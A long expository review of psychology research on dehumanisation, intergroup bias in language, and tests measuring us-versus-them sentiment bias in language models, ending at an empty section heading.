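People ascribe fewer secondary emotions, such as guilt, to outsiders. Demoulin and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity probably isn't the main cause, though they don't rule out some influence. Unfamiliarity could matter because guilt shows less on the face than anger does, so it takes some acquaintance to notice. Cortes and colleagues reasoned that if familiarity explained the difference, people should ascribe the most secondary emotions to themselves, since they know their own feelings best. But Canary Islanders ascribed no more of them to themselves than to islanders in general.

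### Belief in a fixed nature

Leyens and colleagues explained these results by essentialism, drawing on a distinction that Rothbart and Taylor made in 1992. People think a lion has a nature that makes it a lion whatever anybody calls it, while a table is a table only because people use it as one. Social groups are like tables, since people drew their boundaries for their own purposes, but people tend to think of them as if they were lions. Someone who believes that two groups have different essences can easily come to believe that only one of them has the full human essence. The other group's poverty or bad manners then seem to come from what its members are, and their circumstances no longer seem to need explaining.

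Nick Haslam and his colleagues (2005) found that people have two ideas of what is human. The first covers traits that separate humans from animals, such as civility, refinement and rationality. The second covers traits that seem basic to human nature, such as warmth, emotional depth and curiosity, even if other animals share some of them. People regarded only the second set as an essence. Secondary emotions fit better in the first set, so the experiments on emotions may not measure whether people deny outsiders a human essence.

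Haslam's theory describes two forms of dehumanisation. *Animalistic* dehumanisation denies people the qualities that animals lack, and treats them as coarse, childish or driven by instinct. *Mechanistic* dehumanisation denies them warmth and depth, and treats them as cold and interchangeable, like machines. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) summarises experiments in which the two forms occurred separately. Italians denied Haitians the first set of qualities but not the second, and did the opposite with Japanese people. In both cases, participants who denied more were less willing to help earthquake victims from that country. Anglo-Australians rated ethnic Chinese people above their own group on the first set and below it on the second.

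Haslam's categories look rather like warmth and competence under other names. His human nature includes warmth, his uniquely human qualities include intelligence, and the Australians' view of Chinese people would fit in the "envy" corner of Fiske's table. This overlap doesn't make Haslam's theory wrong, but a portrayal of a group as clever and unfeeling supports both theories equally well.

There is less direct evidence that essentialism makes people care less about outsiders. *Intergroup Reconciliation between Flemings and Walloons*, a survey of Belgium's two main language groups, found that Flemings who believed more strongly in group essences differed from other Flemings in their trust, empathy and anger towards Walloons. Among Walloons, the same belief was not significantly related to any of these feelings. Essentialism may make outsiders easier to dismiss in some conflicts but not be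 enough on its own to make people dismiss them.

### Saying it openly

Kteily and colleagues asked people directly whether they saw some groups as less human than others. Infrahumanisation is supposed to be unconscious, and researchers had long assumed that few people would say such a thing outright. The researchers showed Americans the "Ascent of Man" picture, in which five silhouettes progress from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. Participants first read that people vary in how human-like they seem, then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how evolved the average member of each of 13 groups was.

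The 172 participants in the analysis rated Europeans and Japanese people about as highly as Americans. They rated Chinese people, South Koreans and Mexican immigrants somewhat lower. They rated Arabs 10.6 points below Americans and Muslims 14.0 points below.

The wording encourages people to rank groups, so the researchers showed the picture to another 96 Americans without any instructions. They rated Americans at 91 and Muslims at 78, almost the same as before. Their ratings of Muslims varied much more, with a standard deviation of 31 points, compared with 17 for Americans. The average difference therefore probably combines many people who saw little or no difference with a minority who saw a very large one.

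The gap can be much wider in a violent conflict. In *The enemy as animal* (2017), a survey of about 500 Israelis, respondents rated Palestinians 40 points below their own group on average, and a quarter of respondents rated them more than 69 points below. These figures can shift, though, because *Salience Matters* (2023) found that ratings of a group depend partly on which other groups appear on the same page.

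### From a low opinion to harm

Psychologists call the most serious consequence of such beliefs moral exclusion. In Susan Opotow's 1990 account, people come to believe that morality and fairness don't apply to certain others. They then see those others as expendable or undeserving, and harming them as acceptable or even just. People who are unkind to someone who still counts morally will usually feel a need to justify it, but they feel no such need when the person doesn't count.

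Demoulin and colleagues think that moral exclusion lies at the far end of a continuum that starts with infrahumanisation. Some of the evidence from *The Ascent of Man* is hard to reconcile with that view. Kteily and colleagues surveyed Americans after the Boston Marathon bombings and Britons after two Muslim men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in Woolwich. Open dehumanisation rose sharply straight after the attacks, but subtle dehumanisation did not. If the two were degrees of the same thing, one might expect them to rise together. Open dehumanisation also strongly predicted support for torture and retaliation, but the surveys don't show which caused which. People who are furious about an attack may want revenge first and rate a group as less human afterwards.

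Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) avoided this problem by controlling what participants heard before they could do harm. Participants acted as teachers and punished groups of students at a distance with electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks if the experimenter had described the group in dehumanising terms. This experiment is the most relevant to text because only the description changed. But dehumanising descriptions are also insulting, and the experiment can't show whether the dehumanisation or the insult had the effect.

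Reduced empathy may also play a part. In experiments by Mina Cikara and colleagues, people felt less sympathy for a rival team's misfortunes than for their own team's, and sometimes enjoyed them. The reaction seems to depend more on whose misfortune it is than on how kind the observer is in general. Kteily and colleagues measured empathy with a standard questionnaire, and none of its four scales was related to how far participants dehumanised other groups. Someone who is moved by novels and worries about strangers may still place Muslims low on the slider. Agreement with statements such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups" predicted dehumanisation better.

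People may also help less when they feel less sympathy. After Hurricane Katrina, Cuddy and colleagues (2007) asked people whether they intended to help the victims and how much grief, guilt and similar emotions they thought the victims felt. Black and Latino participants attributed fewer of these emotions to White victims than to Black and Latino victims, while White participants hardly distinguished between the groups. Participants who attributed more of these emotions to victims were also more willing to help.

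### Is it dehumanisation or dislike?

"Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis", by the psychologist Harriet Over, raises a series of objections to this whole line of research. Leyens and colleagues had included words for unpleasant secondary emotions, such as guilt and remorse, so that a mere preference for one's own group couldn't explain the results. Over points out that an unpleasant emotion can still reflect well on the person who feels it. Most people think better of a wrongdoer who feels remorse, so someone who credits their own group with more remorse may just be saying that it is kind.

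Emotions such as arrogance and contempt can help show whether people deny outsiders humanity or merely dislike them, because people think of these emotions as both uniquely human and unkind. People should ascribe less arrogance to outsiders if they deny them humanity, but more if they merely dislike them. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, tested this with seven pairs of groups, including political and religious groups and some that they created in the laboratory. Participants ascribed fewer kind emotions and more unkind ones to outsiders, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human.

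Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues, including Over, then checked how many earlier studies had the same problem in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (2025). They collected the emotion words from 152 studies and had 600 people rate 250 such words. One group of 200 rated how uniquely human each emotion was, another rated how kind a person who often felt it would be, and a third rated how pleasant it was. In 121 of the studies (80%), the "human" words suggested a kinder person than the "animal" words did in at least one comparison. These included the word-list experiments by Leyens and colleagues. Another 25 studies had the opposite imbalance, and only six had none.

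With 200 people rating every word for kindness, even a small imbalance would be detected, so the 80% may exaggerate how many studies were seriously distorted. The average imbalance was fairly large, however ($d = 0.65$). Researchers could have avoided it, but they had tended to choose the nicer human emotions. Across all 250 words, the more human emotions were very slightly less kind, and raters put "wickedness" among both the ten most human and the ten least kind. The reaction-time experiment in Tenerife probably has the same flaw, since it compared guilt and remorse with cruelty and rage.

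Bunce and colleagues also tested whether the imbalance affects results. They recruited 140 right-wing British Christians, who rated how strongly Christians and Muslims typically feel various emotions. Each participant used two sets of words from earlier studies, the one with the largest difference in kindness and the one with the smallest. The average ratings, out of 100, were:

| Set of words | Emotions | Christians | Muslims | Difference |
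|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Secondary | 70.2 | 60.6 | 9.6 |
| Unbalanced | Primary | 63.9 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| Balanced | Secondary | 66.7 | 62.1 | 4.6 |
| Balanced | Primary | 65.7 | 61.4 | 4.3 |

Infrahumanisation is the extent to which the gap between the groups is bigger for secondary emotions than for primary ones:

$$I = (S_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{out}}) - (P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{out}})$$

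Here $S$ and $P$ are the average ratings for secondary and primary emotions. The unbalanced words give $9.6 - 0.7 = 8.9$ points, a clear case of infrahumanisation. The balanced words give $4.6 - 4.3 = 0.3$, which is not significantly different from zero. The participants still showed bias, since they ascribed more emotion of both kinds to Christians and rated Christians above Muslims on the Ascent scale. But they no longer seemed to withhold secondary emotions in particular.

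This compares only two sets of words, and they differ in more than kindness. "Contentment" is even a primary emotion in one and a secondary emotion in the other. Still, it is a serious warning for anyone looking for infrahumanisation in a language model's stories. If a model gives one group compassion and remorse and another group anger and fear, it may be portraying the second group as less kind, not as less human.

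Jeroen Vaes, Paladino and Haslam defended the field in a joint reply to Over. Vaes has since argued that many more studies than Enock and colleagues "would like to admit" show dehumanisation over and above prejudice. The review by Bunce and colleagues weakens that claim for emotion words, but it left out studies that used other methods. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) also defends the concept, but grants that measuring it with lists of traits has problems. The Ascent scale avoids those lists, and Kteily and colleagues found that it predicted hostile attitudes even after they controlled for dislike of the group. Someone could still drag the slider to the ape as an insult without believing that the group is less human. Even so, the dispute has weakened the case for subtle dehumanisation more than the case for the open kind.

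Recent studies of subtle dehumanization have mostly failed to support it. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization* (2026) found no sign of it in how children judged peers who didn't conform to gender norms. In *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024), punishment depended on whether people thought someone had a bad character. Enock and Over (2023), in *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, reached a similar conclusion about the link Cuddy and colleagues had found after Hurricane Katrina between denying people human emotions and being less willing to help them. People were less willing to help those they thought of as spiteful or arrogant, and once the researchers accounted for this, denying them human emotions made no further difference.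 Outsiders may therefore lose help and fair treatment because people think badly of their character, even when everyone regards them as entirely human.

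## Studies of how people's own writing sets outsiders apart

The experiments on minimal groups and dehumanisation mostly measured choices, ratings and reaction times, but a language model learns from text. It can pick up people's habits of mind only if those habits leave traces in what people write. Researchers have found such traces, hardly any of which involve an insult, in pronouns, in how general a description is, in which of two groups a writer tries to explain, and in how people write when they pretend to be someone else.

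### Pronouns

In *Us and Them*, Perdue, Dovidio and colleagues (1990) tested whether seeing something beside the word "we" or "they" makes people feel better or worse about it. Twenty-three students believed they were taking a test of verbal skill. On each of 108 trials, they saw a pronoun next to a nonsense syllable on a screen and pressed a key to say which was a real word. For half the students, the syllable "xeh" always appeared with "we", "us" or "ours", and "yof" always appeared with "they", "them" or "theirs". The other half saw the reverse. Four more syllables appeared with pronouns such as "he", "you" and "mine".

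Afterwards the students rated how pleasant each syllable was. On a scale where 0 is a student's own average, the "we" syllable scored 0.68, the "they" syllable −0.35 and the four comparison syllables −0.08. The students rated the "we" syllable reliably higher than the comparison syllables, but did not rate the "they" syllable reliably lower. No student had noticed the pattern.

In a second experiment, the researchers flashed a pronoun too briefly to read and then showed an adjective, which students had to classify as good or bad. They recognised bad traits about a tenth of a second faster after "they", "them" or "theirs" than after "we", "us" or "ours". Either hostility towards "them" or a tendency for "we" to slow the recognition of bad traits could explain this difference, so a third experiment added a neutral comparison, a row of x's. Students took 747 milliseconds to decide that a good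 trait could describe a person after "we", 810 after "they" and 804 after the x's. For bad traits, too, "they" had almost exactly the same effect as the x's. In these experiments "we" had positive associations and "they" was close to neutral, which fits Brewer's argument that people can favour their own group without hostility to others.

In *A psycholinguistic study of intergroup bias and its cultural propagation*, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2024) ran two online experiments with 922 participants and scored how positive the words were in the descriptions participants wrote of ingroups and outgroups. People used more positive words for their own group, especially when the examples they had read beforehand were negative. The evidence that they used more negative words for the other group was weak. In the second experiment, participants passed descriptions along a chain, and praise for the ingroup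 spread at a higher rate than criticism of the outgroup. If writing on the web spreads in a similar way, much of its bias will be extra praise for the writer's own group.

### One wrong answer or a lasting trait

A writer can report the same event in more or less general terms. Psychologists rank the options with the linguistic category model, which Semin and Fiedler developed in 1988. Suppose Ruth, the oldest person in her office, has trouble with the new software:

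| Level, from concrete to abstract | Example |
|---|---|
| Verb that describes an action | Ruth clicked the wrong button. |
| Verb that interprets an action | Ruth mishandled the software. |
| Verb for a state of mind | Ruth dislikes computers. |
| Adjective | Ruth is technophobic. |

The first sentence is about one moment, while the last is about Ruth herself and implies that it will happen again. Schoel and Roessel (2014) give a similar pair about a pupil called Cem, who in one version doesn't know the answer to a maths question and in the other "is not well-educated".

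The *linguistic intergroup bias* is a tendency to describe good behaviour by one's own group and bad behaviour by outsiders in abstract terms, and to describe bad behaviour by one's own group and good behaviour by outsiders in concrete terms. In Wenneker and Wigboldus's examples, an ingroup member who does well "is intelligent", but an outsider who does well "gave the right answer to the question". Maass and colleagues (1989), in *Language use in intergroup contexts*, found the bias both when people chose from ready-made descriptions and when they used their own words. A third experiment indicated that such wording helps stereotypes persist.

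Arcuri and Maass (1993), in *Linguistic intergroup bias and implicit attributions*, point out that a concrete verb like "mishandled" makes a person seem more responsible for what happened than a more abstract verb like "dislikes" does, but suggests less strongly that it will happen again. Their participants still chose the more concrete wording for their own group's failures, so the bias doesn't simply shift blame. People seem willing to admit that their side did something wrong as long as it isn't taken as typical of their side.

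There are two explanations for this, with different consequences for a language model. People may want to protect their group, or they may use general terms for whatever they expect. Maass and colleagues (1995), in *Linguistic intergroup bias*, separated the two by asking 151 northern and southern Italians to describe behaviour that either fitted or contradicted regional stereotypes. Participants described the stereotypical behaviour more abstractly whether it was good or bad. The researchers found the same pattern when they created the expectations themselves. But in a second paper with the same main title, Maass, Ceccarelli and Rudin (1996) found that the bias grew when they threatened people's group identity, both among hunters and environmentalists and among northern and southern Italians. Expectation probably produces much of the bias, regardless of which group the writer belongs to.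 Loyalty to the writer's own group adds to it when people feel that group is under attack.

The bias is harder to find outside the laboratory. *How people talk about each other* (2022) criticises earlier researchers for coding texts by hand and looking at little beyond how abstract the verbs were. *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias* (2023) therefore studied a large collection of English tweets, measuring how specific each tweet was and what feeling it expressed. A later paper, *Do they mean 'us'?* (2024), reports that in this line of work neural networks could tell whether a tweet concerned an ingroup or an outgroup member more accurately than people could, but the researchers' tests did not reveal differences that a human reader would recognise. This weakens the claim that abstraction is the main trace of bias in everyday writing. It also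 means a program can learn a difference between "us" and "them" that nobody has managed to describe.

*Do they mean 'us'?* summarises a study by Merullo and colleagues (2019) of how commentators described American football players. The commentators were more likely to call white players intelligent and to refer to them by first name.

It is also unclear how much this wording affects readers. *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions* notes that earlier researchers disagreed about whether abstract or concrete words make a stronger impression on readers when the information contradicts their beliefs.

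### Who gets explained

Suppose a survey finds that women and men vote differently. A writer could explain this equally well by what women care about or by what men care about. Miller, Taylor and Buck (1991), in *Gender gaps*, asked people to explain such differences among voters, college professors and elementary school teachers. The explanations for voters and professors focused more on women, while those for teachers focused more on men. People explain whichever sex departs from their picture of a typical member of the category. When asked to think of a typical American voter, nearly all participants thought of a man.

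Hegarty and Pratto (2001) found the same pattern in three experiments in which 288 people wrote explanations for differences between gay and straight men. Participants focused on gay men, but they gave both groups equal attention when gay men made up the larger sample, or when the overall category was people with AIDS, in which they saw gay men as more typical than straight men. They were also more likely to attribute gay men's behaviour to a fixed nature when it matched a stereotype. Focusing explanations on one group can therefore lead to essentialism.

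*Black figures on White ground* (2025) extends this to race, with five experiments on 854 people in the United States. In one, students read invented figures for how many Black and White Americans had given to charity, and explained the difference in their own words. Coders then counted how many attributes of each group the explanations mentioned:

| | Attributes of Black Americans | Attributes of White Americans |
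|---|---|---|
| Black Americans gave more | 3.03 | 1.21 |
| White Americans gave more | 1.82 | 1.66 |

Students wrote at length about why Black Americans were the more generous group, but when White Americans were more generous, students wrote less about that generosity and divided their attention almost evenly between the two groups.

Most participants in the first four experiments were probably White, so they might have been treating their own group as normal. The fifth experiment tested this in 2024 with 143 White and 142 Black participants, who explained why a blood pressure drug had worked better for one race than the other. On average, they mentioned 1.28 attributes of Black people and 0.18 of White people. The participant's race made no detectable difference, so Black participants also took White people as the standard for comparison.

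The results about women voters can't be explained by people sensibly choosing to explain the smaller group, because women are about as numerous as men. In an experiment about trust in the police, students also mentioned more attributes of Black Americans when they read that 700 of the 1,000 people surveyed were Black. But among 55 public service workers in New York who explained the results of a drug treatment programme, the overall difference was too small to be statistically significant.

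Scholars write this way too. Hegarty and Buechel (2006) found that when psychologists reported gender differences in published research, they focused their explanations on women and girls more often than on men and boys. Other experiments suggest that such explanations make the lower-status group seem less powerful and its position more legitimate, even if every sentence is polite and accurate.

### The default person on the web

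The same default can be measured in ordinary writing. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used embeddings of single words, which represent each word as a list of numbers summarising which other words tend to occur around it. The embeddings came from over 630 billion words in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers also use to train language models. In these embeddings, "scientist" and "researcher" have a cosine similarity of 0.767, compared with 0.036 for "scientist" and "instead".

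The researchers compared 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, with a medium effect size ($d = 0.465$). The difference in similarity was only 0.017, but it was consistent across many pairs of words. Leaving out "man" and "he" gave similar results, so the old habit of using those words for everyone doesn't fully explain the difference.

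Their next finding is more useful for recognising othering in generated text. They had raters pick out which of 538 words for personality traits were stereotypical of women or of men. Words for men were about equally close to both sets of traits, so "brave" and "compassionate" fit a man about equally well. Words for women were closer to the traits stereotypical of women, so this writing tends to describe women with a narrower range of traits than men. A second set of 178 traits gave the same result.

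Lee (2024) found a similar pattern for race in a billion words of American English text spanning 30 years. The study placed racial and ethnic groups on two scales, superiority and how American they seemed, and found a familiar racial ranking in the language. Asian people ranked as more American than Hispanic people.

Neither study can show who wrote which words, so a slant in the combined text could come from most writers or from a minority who write a lot. Either way, it would affect a model trained on that text.

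### Writing as someone else

It is often hard to tell how accurately people describe a group. In *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) addressed this by comparing people's portrayals of another race with self-descriptions by members of that race. They asked Black and White crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to answer a set of prompts twice, once as themselves and once as someone of the other race but the same gender.

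The researchers then trained programs to tell the real answers from the imagined ones and examined which words indicated that an answer was imagined. Some of the most useful clues were well-known stereotypes. Generalisations and stereotypes also seemed more common among the White participants than the Black ones.

Part of this may come from the task. Someone who has to write as a Black woman will probably try to make her race noticeable, whereas a Black woman writing about her own weekend has no reason to. The task doesn't explain the difference between Black and White participants as easily, since everyone had the same one. White participants may have known less about Black people's lives than Black participants knew about White people's. They may also have had more standard signs of race to draw on, because White people usually go unnamed as a group and so have fewer such signs.

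This weakness makes the experiment a good comparison for language models, because users give models the same task. Inspired by these human answers, *Marked Personas* (2023) asked models to describe imagined people of different identities.

### What a model trained on such writing should do

If a model learns equally from two groups with opposite biases, such as Princeton and Rutgers students writing about each other, those biases may cancel out. The bias in pronouns won't, because both groups call themselves "we" and write favourably about themselves. A model should therefore continue a sentence that begins with "We" more favourably than one that begins with "They", and most of the difference should come from positive continuations of "We".

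Black and White participants both focused on Black Americans when explaining how the two groups differ, so adding more text by Black authors to the training data may not remove that habit. A model asked why two groups differ will probably focus on the one that isn't the default. Asked for a story about "a person", it will probably write about a man more often than a woman. It will probably also give women a narrower set of traits than men. The prediction about abstract wording is less certain because the tests on tweets revealed little, but such wording should be most common where behaviour fits a stereotype that most writers know.

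If outsiders wrote most of a model's training text about a group, then when a user asks the model to write in that group's voice, the result will probably resemble the imagined self-descriptions more than the real ones. Instruction tuning may not prevent this, because people may not find an affectionate portrait offensive even if it is full of stereotypes.

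## Sentence-completion tests of us and them in language models

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested the prediction about "we" and "they" on 77 language models. They gave 56 of the models only the words "We are" or "They are" and had them finish the sentence. The rest were instruction-tuned and needed a longer prompt.

### Two thousand sentences per model

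The test went like this:

1. Each model continued "We are" or "They are" for up to 50 words or pieces of words.
2. The researchers threw out very short sentences and ones that overlapped too much with others, which usually removed 40 to 70% of the output. They went on until they had at least 1,000 sentences of each kind.
3. A separate program, a sentiment classifier developed on tweets, labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.
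4. For each model, a logistic regression estimated how much the opening pronoun changed the odds of a positive label. A second regression did the same for a negative label.

The first regression has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{We} + \beta_2\,\text{Variety} + \beta_3\,\text{Length}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a positive label and "We" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. Variety is the number of different words in the sentence divided by the total number. The quantity of interest is the odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, which is 1 if the pronoun makes no difference.

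Hu and colleagues define ingroup solidarity as "we" sentences being positive more often than "they" sentences, and outgroup hostility as "they" sentences being negative more often than "we" sentences. Across the 56 models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "we" than after "they", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "they" than after "we".

The paper words these results as "more likely", which makes them sound bigger than they are, because odds are not probabilities. The 2023 preprint gives the other numbers needed to convert them. Take a typical model and a sentence of average length in which nine words out of ten are different. The odds of a positive "they" sentence are then $0.25 \times 1.95^{0.9}$, or about 0.46, and multiplying by 1.93 gives 0.88 for "we". Odds of 0.46 are a probability of 0.46/1.46, or 31%, and odds of 0.88 are 47%. The same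 steps for negative sentences, with neutral ones making up the remainder, give:

| Opening | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are" | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| "They are" | 31% | 48% | 21% |

The models wrote more positive than negative sentences about "them". The gap between "us" and "them" was 16 percentage points for positive sentences and 10 for negative ones, although the odds ratio was larger for negative sentences. This fits the laboratory experiments by Perdue and colleagues, in which "we" had pleasant associations and "they" was close to neutral.

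It doesn't confirm them, though, because this test has no neutral comparison like the row of x's that Perdue and colleagues used. An opening such as "People are" might have worked as one. Without it, what Hu and colleagues call outgroup hostility could equally be a tendency to avoid writing anything bad about "us".

### The models that showed no effect

Four of the 56 models showed no ingroup solidarity: the smallest versions of BLOOMZ and Cerebras-GPT, Google's text-bison, and Gemma-7B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of a small Google model. Six showed no outgroup hostility: text-bison, all four sizes of BLOOMZ, and the smallest version of BLOOM, the base model for BLOOMZ.

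Some of these results came close to significance. Because they ran 112 tests, Hu and colleagues counted a result as significant only if chance would produce it less than about once in 2,500 tries. The smallest Cerebras-GPT missed that threshold even though its odds of a positive sentence were 30% higher after "we". Text-bison, by contrast, showed almost no effect, with odds ratios of 0.96 and 1.03.

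Gemma-7B-IT was no more positive about "us" than about "them", but its odds of writing a negative sentence were 8.66 times as high after "they" as after "we", the largest ratio in the study. The margin of error is wide, from 5.1 to 14.7, which suggests that the model wrote very few negative "we" sentences. If only 1.5% of its "we" sentences were negative, a ratio of 8.66 would mean that about 12% of its "they" sentences were. A model can therefore have a large odds ratio even if it rarely writes negative sentences about either group.

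### Compared with the web

Hu and colleagues ran the same analysis on human writing. They took sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" from four large collections of text that developers use to train models. The odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "we", and the odds of a negative one were 70% higher after "they" (69% in the preprint). The collections differ a good deal:

| Collection | Positive after "we" (odds ratio) | Negative after "they" (odds ratio) |
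|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 1.65 | 2.21 |
| OpenWebText (a copy of GPT-2's training text) | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| OLM (web pages from late 2022) | 1.36 | 1.80 |
| The Pile (web pages and specialist sources) | 1.97 | 1.43 |

In 44 of the 56 models, solidarity did not differ detectably from the human average, and in 42, hostility did not. This is what one would expect if models pick up both tendencies from their training text, though failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

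The 14 models that did differ from the human average in hostility were all above it. They include six of the seven models in Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 families, with odds ratios from 3.87 to 7.90. Some models might exaggerate people's hostility toward outgroups. Alternatively, they might write fewer negative "we" sentences than people do, as Gemma-7B-IT probably does, or their training text might have differed from these four collections. Larger models showed no more solidarity and only very slightly more hostility, so size explains little of the difference.

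The main result held up under several checks. Ten other ways of scoring sentiment gave broadly similar results to the original one. "We" and "they" sentences tend to be about different topics, but when the researchers controlled for topic in 51 models, 44 still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility.

### The trouble with testing chatbots

A chatbot given only the words "We are" responds to the message instead of continuing the sentence. GPT-4 replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. When the researchers asked it to finish the sentence, it repeatedly produced nearly the same one. In a sample of ten completions, five described "we" as ready for some challenge and three offered to assist the user.

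To get more variety, the researchers put a random sentence from the web in front of the request. With this prompt, the instruction-tuned models showed smaller gaps than the base models had. Most odds ratios were below 2, and several gaps were too small to detect. But because the base models had been given a different prompt, some of the apparent improvement in chatbots may come from the prompt the researchers needed to use. Results were mixed for the few models that could handle both prompts. Text-bison, for example, showed no bias when it continued the two words alone, but showed more of both kinds of bias when given a context sentence. Comparisons of matched models suggest that the extra training also helps.

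Most of these models date from between 2019 and early 2024, and nobody should take the results as a description of current chatbots.

### A later test with a model as judge

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Gemma-2, Grok-3 and Llama-3.1. They asked for distinct, creative sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Then, as their main measure, GPT-4.1 scored each sentence from 0 (neutral or inclusive) to 100 (strong favouritism or strong hostility). The averages were:

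| Model | "We are" | "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| Grok-3 | 69.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-2 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 |

Prama and colleagues conclude that all five models show ingroup solidarity and all but DeepSeek show outgroup hostility. The exception for DeepSeek is puzzling, since its score for "they" is almost the same as Grok's.

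The scores are the larger problem. A neutral sentence is supposed to score 0, but the paper's sample of "they" sentences includes people growing tomatoes, learning the piano and running late for a meeting, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 45 to 64. The scale also does not distinguish pride from hatred. "They are evil and should be eliminated" scored 100, and so did a sentence in which "we" were advocates for evidence-based policymaking.

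GPT-4.1 scored the sentences from every model, including its own. Prama and colleagues chose it because its scores came closest to human ones on 500 test sentences, with an average error of 12.6 points. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out over a thousand sentences, but not if GPT-4.1 consistently scored some kinds of sentence too high, such as political ones or ones in its own style.

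The researchers also ran a simpler check without a judge. They scored the sentences using a dictionary that rates how happy each word is from 1 to 9, and "they" sentences scored 0.47 lower on average than "we" sentences. Words such as "victim", "fear" and "blame" were more common in "they" sentences, and "proud" and "freedom" were less so. But the dictionary rates "we" as a happy word, so every "We are" sentence scores slightly higher regardless of the words that follow.

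### Giving a model a side

Prama and colleagues also told the models to consider themselves a conservative or a liberal in American politics. Scores for "they" sentences rose sharply. GPT-4.1's score went from 45.2 with no persona to 68.6 as a liberal and 87.2 as a conservative, and Llama-3.1's went from 63.6 to 91.4 and 94.7. In every model, conservative personas scored higher than liberal ones on hostility, while liberal personas generally scored at least as high on solidarity.

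The change in vocabulary is easier to interpret than the scores. With no persona, the words most closely associated with "they" included "lovely", "gorgeous" and "dancing". With a conservative persona, they included "hypocritical" and "undermining", and with a liberal one, "hypocritical" and "marginalizing". The models have evidently learned how partisans talk about each other, and a single sentence of instruction is enough to elicit that language.

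The difference between the two personas is harder to interpret. American conservatives may write more harshly about their opponents than liberals do, or the models may only portray them that way, or GPT-4.1 may judge conservative sentences more severely. Comparing the models' sentences with ones written by actual conservatives and liberals could help separate these explanations.

An earlier test also gave models a side, but asked for ratings instead of sentences. *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 17 statements, some expressing individualism and others collectivism. The models answered in six languages, first without a persona and then with one. The persona valued individualism in English, French and German, and collectivism in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

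The persona slightly raised agreement with "its own" values. It lowered agreement with the opposite values by 3.45 times as much for GPT-3.5, 5.18 times as much for Gemini Pro and 1.84 times as much for Llama 2. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a stronger bias against outgroups than in favour of ingroups, which would be the reverse of what Brewer found in people.

Much of the imbalance probably comes from the scale. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 already agreed with nearly everything. In English, it gave individualist statements an average of 7.00, which left room to rise by only 2 points, and collectivist ones 7.37, which left room to fall by more than 6. With the persona, the scores moved to 8.49 and 3.41, which is 75% of the possible rise and 62% of the possible fall. As a share of the possible change, the shift towards the persona's own values was the larger of the two in four of the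 six languages.

The instructions also determined much of the outcome. They described "a person attributing extremely more importance to Individualism", and such a person could hardly keep endorsing collectivism at the same rate. Besides, the statements are about values, so a model can reject "collectivism" without writing anything about collectivists.

### Whose word is "doekoe"?

Researchers have given newer models a different kind of test, matching words to people. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) studies a variety of Dutch that young people in multicultural neighbourhoods developed. Straattaal borrows many words from the languages of migrants. For example, money is "geld" in standard Dutch and "doekoe" in Straattaal.

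Each model assigned every word in a list to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas. The words came from a set of 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents. A score of 1 means the model always assigned Straattaal words to the name associated with a migration background and standard Dutch words to the other name, and 0 means no pattern.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 |
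| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

Two of the most capable models had the strongest associations, so these associations don't necessarily fade as models improve. Size doesn't fully explain the scores, because the smaller Gemma scored higher than the larger one. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the strongest models may know Straattaal better. Forty Dutch speakers who did a similar task averaged 0.84, about the same as the top two models.

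Whether this counts as othering is debatable. Straattaal developed among the children of migrants, and a model that didn't link it to its speakers would be less accurate about the Netherlands. The scores show that models draw a boundary where Dutch people do, but they aren't evidence of contempt, and Oldenhof and colleagues hesitate even to call the association an attitude.

The results on perspective are more relevant to "us" and "them". Models told to answer as Straattaal users made fewer stereotypical matches than models told to answer as non-users. In a separate rating task, every model that answered as a user rated Straattaal above standard Dutch. Among the human participants, users rated Straattaal about 21 points higher relative to standard Dutch than non-users did, on a 100-point scale. But participants as a whole rated it 44 points below standard Dutch, so even the users probably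 preferred the standard on average. The models seem to have followed a simple rule that people favour their own group, and followed it more strictly than the human participants did.

### Can a program have an "us"?

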